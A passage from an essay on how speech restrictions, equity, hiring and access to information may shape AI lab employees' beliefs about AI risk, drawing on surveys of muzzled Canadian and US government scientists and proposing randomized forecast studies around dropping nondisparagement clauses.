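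Contract terms offered less protection against the risk to his beliefs. He planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views on AI, and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. He would not promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn something. That seems right, since refusing ever to be persuaded by an employer would also be a bias.

His most useful precaution was publishing his views before he started at the lab. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. If he gives a figure of 3% in 2028, readers can ask him what evidence changed his mind. He is only one person, though, and unusually careful. Very few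 lab employees have left such a detailed record of their earlier views.

In the discussion below his post, readers asked why he and others accepted equity. One Anthropic employee replied that equity contributed a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on their judgement. The employee was more concerned about pressure from their social environment, from having a stable high-status job, and from not wanting to hurt people's feelings. Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to believe the answer.

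That employee's list includes no formal speech rules. If the list is accurate, a lab could abolish publication review and nondisparagement clauses and still leave most of the pressure in place.

### Government scientists under media rules

Some governments have restricted their scientists in ways that resemble message discipline. In 2007 Canada's environment department began requiring communications staff to coordinate all media interviews with its scientists, and several other departments did the same. In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union, invited 15,398 federal scientists to take a survey about this, and 4,069 did.

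According to PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013), 24% of respondents said that someone had often or sometimes asked them to exclude or alter information in a government document for non-scientific reasons. After about six years of such rules, the respondents had not come to accept them. Of those surveyed, 74% thought the sharing of findings had become too restricted, and 71% thought political interference had damaged Canada's ability to base policy on evidence.

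A new government withdrew the communications policy in 2016, and the union won contract clauses recognising scientists' right to speak about their work. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* repeated the survey in 2017, with 3,025 responses.

| Share of responding scientists who said they | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| could not speak freely to the media | 90% | 53% |
| would fear censure or retaliation if they publicly raised a danger | 86% | 73% |
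| had been kept from answering a question they could answer | 37% | 20% |

The last row may not show that such incidents became rarer, because the 2013 question covered the previous five years and the 2017 question covered less than two. Fear also lasted long after the rules ended. One respondent had a director "who seems to not have gotten the memo". In a more recent survey, 92% of Canadian environmental scientists had experienced some interference, although their overall ability to communicate was improving, according to The Conversation's *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*.

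In 2018, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed scientists at 16 US federal agencies. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the survey went to 63,248 email addresses and that the software removed identifying details from the answers. Just over 4,200 people responded, according to the group's *Science Under Trump* (2018). That is only about 7%, though some of the addresses belonged to people who weren't scientists. People with grievances may also have been more willing to reply.

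Of the respondents, 18% said that someone had asked them to leave the phrase "climate change" out of their work, and 20% said they had avoided the phrase or the subject without being told to. Since people in the second group had something to avoid, they clearly still thought climate change was relevant to their work.

The group surveyed six agencies again in 2022, under a different president. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) found that more scientists felt able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But requests to omit politically contentious words were about as common overall as in 2018. At the Food and Drug Administration, the share of scientists who reported such requests rose from 14% to 25%.

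These surveys are good evidence that people can privately disagree with official restrictions for years. But they measured silence, fear and opinions about management, not whether anyone had changed their mind about the climate, a drug or a fish stock. If a scientist had gradually adopted her department's view, she might have felt free to speak because she no longer wanted to say anything the department would object to, and her answers would have counted as evidence that the rules were harmless.

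Canadian scientists probably had better protection against such a change than AI researchers do. Their employers blocked interviews, but many could still publish. One of the union's examples was a geoscientist who couldn't give interviews about research he had already published in Nature. Other experts could still read his paper and tell him if he was wrong, but they can't check an AI researcher's results if those remain confidential. Unlike civil servants, AI researchers can also own shares in their employer.

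### Other reasons to agree with an employer

If a survey found that a lab's staff were much less worried about its latest release than outside experts were, speech rules would be only one possible cause.

The lab may have hired people who worry less about AI risk. Coxon told TIME that many more staff at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there only for the money or hadn't thought much about the stakes. Sun thinks Silicon Valley's use of "doomer" as an insult puts young people off safety work. Hiring, like departures, can therefore change the average opinion at a lab without changing anyone's mind.

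Pay could change people's beliefs even at a lab that let them say anything. If equity is the cause, their opinions should shift as they acquire or sell it, and a change in speech rules should make little difference. Anthropic's listing offers a way to test this. If employees become more pessimistic about the company's safety soon after selling most of their shares, money was probably affecting their judgement. But they might have sold because they had already become more pessimistic, so it would be necessary to know which came first.

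Staff also have better information because they see test results and unreleased models. This could make them calmer about a particular release and more frightened of where AI is heading, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff describe. Coxon, though, pointed to developments that had been in the news. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave, and cited AI's progress in mathematics and the Hugging Face incident.

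Hiring and better information probably influence staff beliefs more than speech restrictions do. Both operate at every lab, whatever its speech rules, and the experiments on repetition and omission found fairly modest effects on opinion over short periods.

Hindsight mostly distorts the evidence from people who have left. Coxon said he regretted his work on AI, but that its dangers were "easy to see with the benefit of hindsight". A former employee who is now alarmed may misremember having been alarmed all along, which would make hidden dissent look more common than it was. Another might prefer to say the company fooled him, because that is less embarrassing than admitting he stayed for the money. Only a record made at the time can correct either account.

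### Forecasts before and after a change of rules

OpenAI missed a good opportunity to record its former staff's private opinions in May 2024, when it released most of them from their nondisparagement agreements. Bad publicity prompted the release, not new knowledge about its models, so a sudden change in those opinions would have been hard to explain by anything other than the release. But nobody seems to have asked the former staff for their estimates beforehand.

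Google could make a better study possible by agreeing to delete the nondisparagement clause from its existing London contracts. An outside organisation would first ask willing employees, in private, how likely it is that Google will report a serious safety incident involving a current model within a year, and how likely it is that most of a panel of independent specialists would call the latest release premature. It would also ask what they would say to a journalist about the release. Google would then delete the clause immediately for a randomly chosen half of these employees, and six months later for the rest. Just before the second deletion, the organisation would ask everyone the same questions again.

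If the clause had only kept people quiet, the first group would become franker about what they would tell a journalist, but their private probabilities would match those of the second group. If it had been shaping their beliefs, the private probabilities should start to differ. The effect of deleting the clause is

(change in the first group) − (change in the second group)

Suppose the first group's average estimate of the probability of an incident rises from 10% to 14%, and the second group's rises from 10% to 13% because a rival's model has caused problems in the meantime. Deleting the clause would then account for only one of the first group's four percentage points, though without the second group it would have seemed to account for all four.

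If individual answers typically move by about 10 percentage points between the two surveys (a standard deviation of 10), the test would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. There may not be that many DeepMind employees with the clause.

Six months may also be too short for beliefs to change. In Canada, most scientists still feared retaliation a year after the government withdrew its policy, and beliefs that took years to form could last as long. If the two groups gave the same answers, we would know that deleting the clause had not quickly changed anyone's beliefs, but the clause might still have changed them before it was deleted.

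A lab could avoid that problem by asking new employees for their forecasts on the day they join, before they see the company's slides, and repeating the questions every year, including after they leave. An outside organisation would have to hold the answers, since few people would tell their employer that they expected it to cause a disaster.

These forecasts would also help show whether staff are calmer than outsiders because they have better information or because they have persuaded themselves. Suppose staff give each of 20 possible incidents a 5% chance, while outside experts give each a 20% chance. If one incident happens, the staff were right to be calmer. If four happen, their access to confidential results didn't make their forecasts better than the outsiders', and the company should try to find out why.
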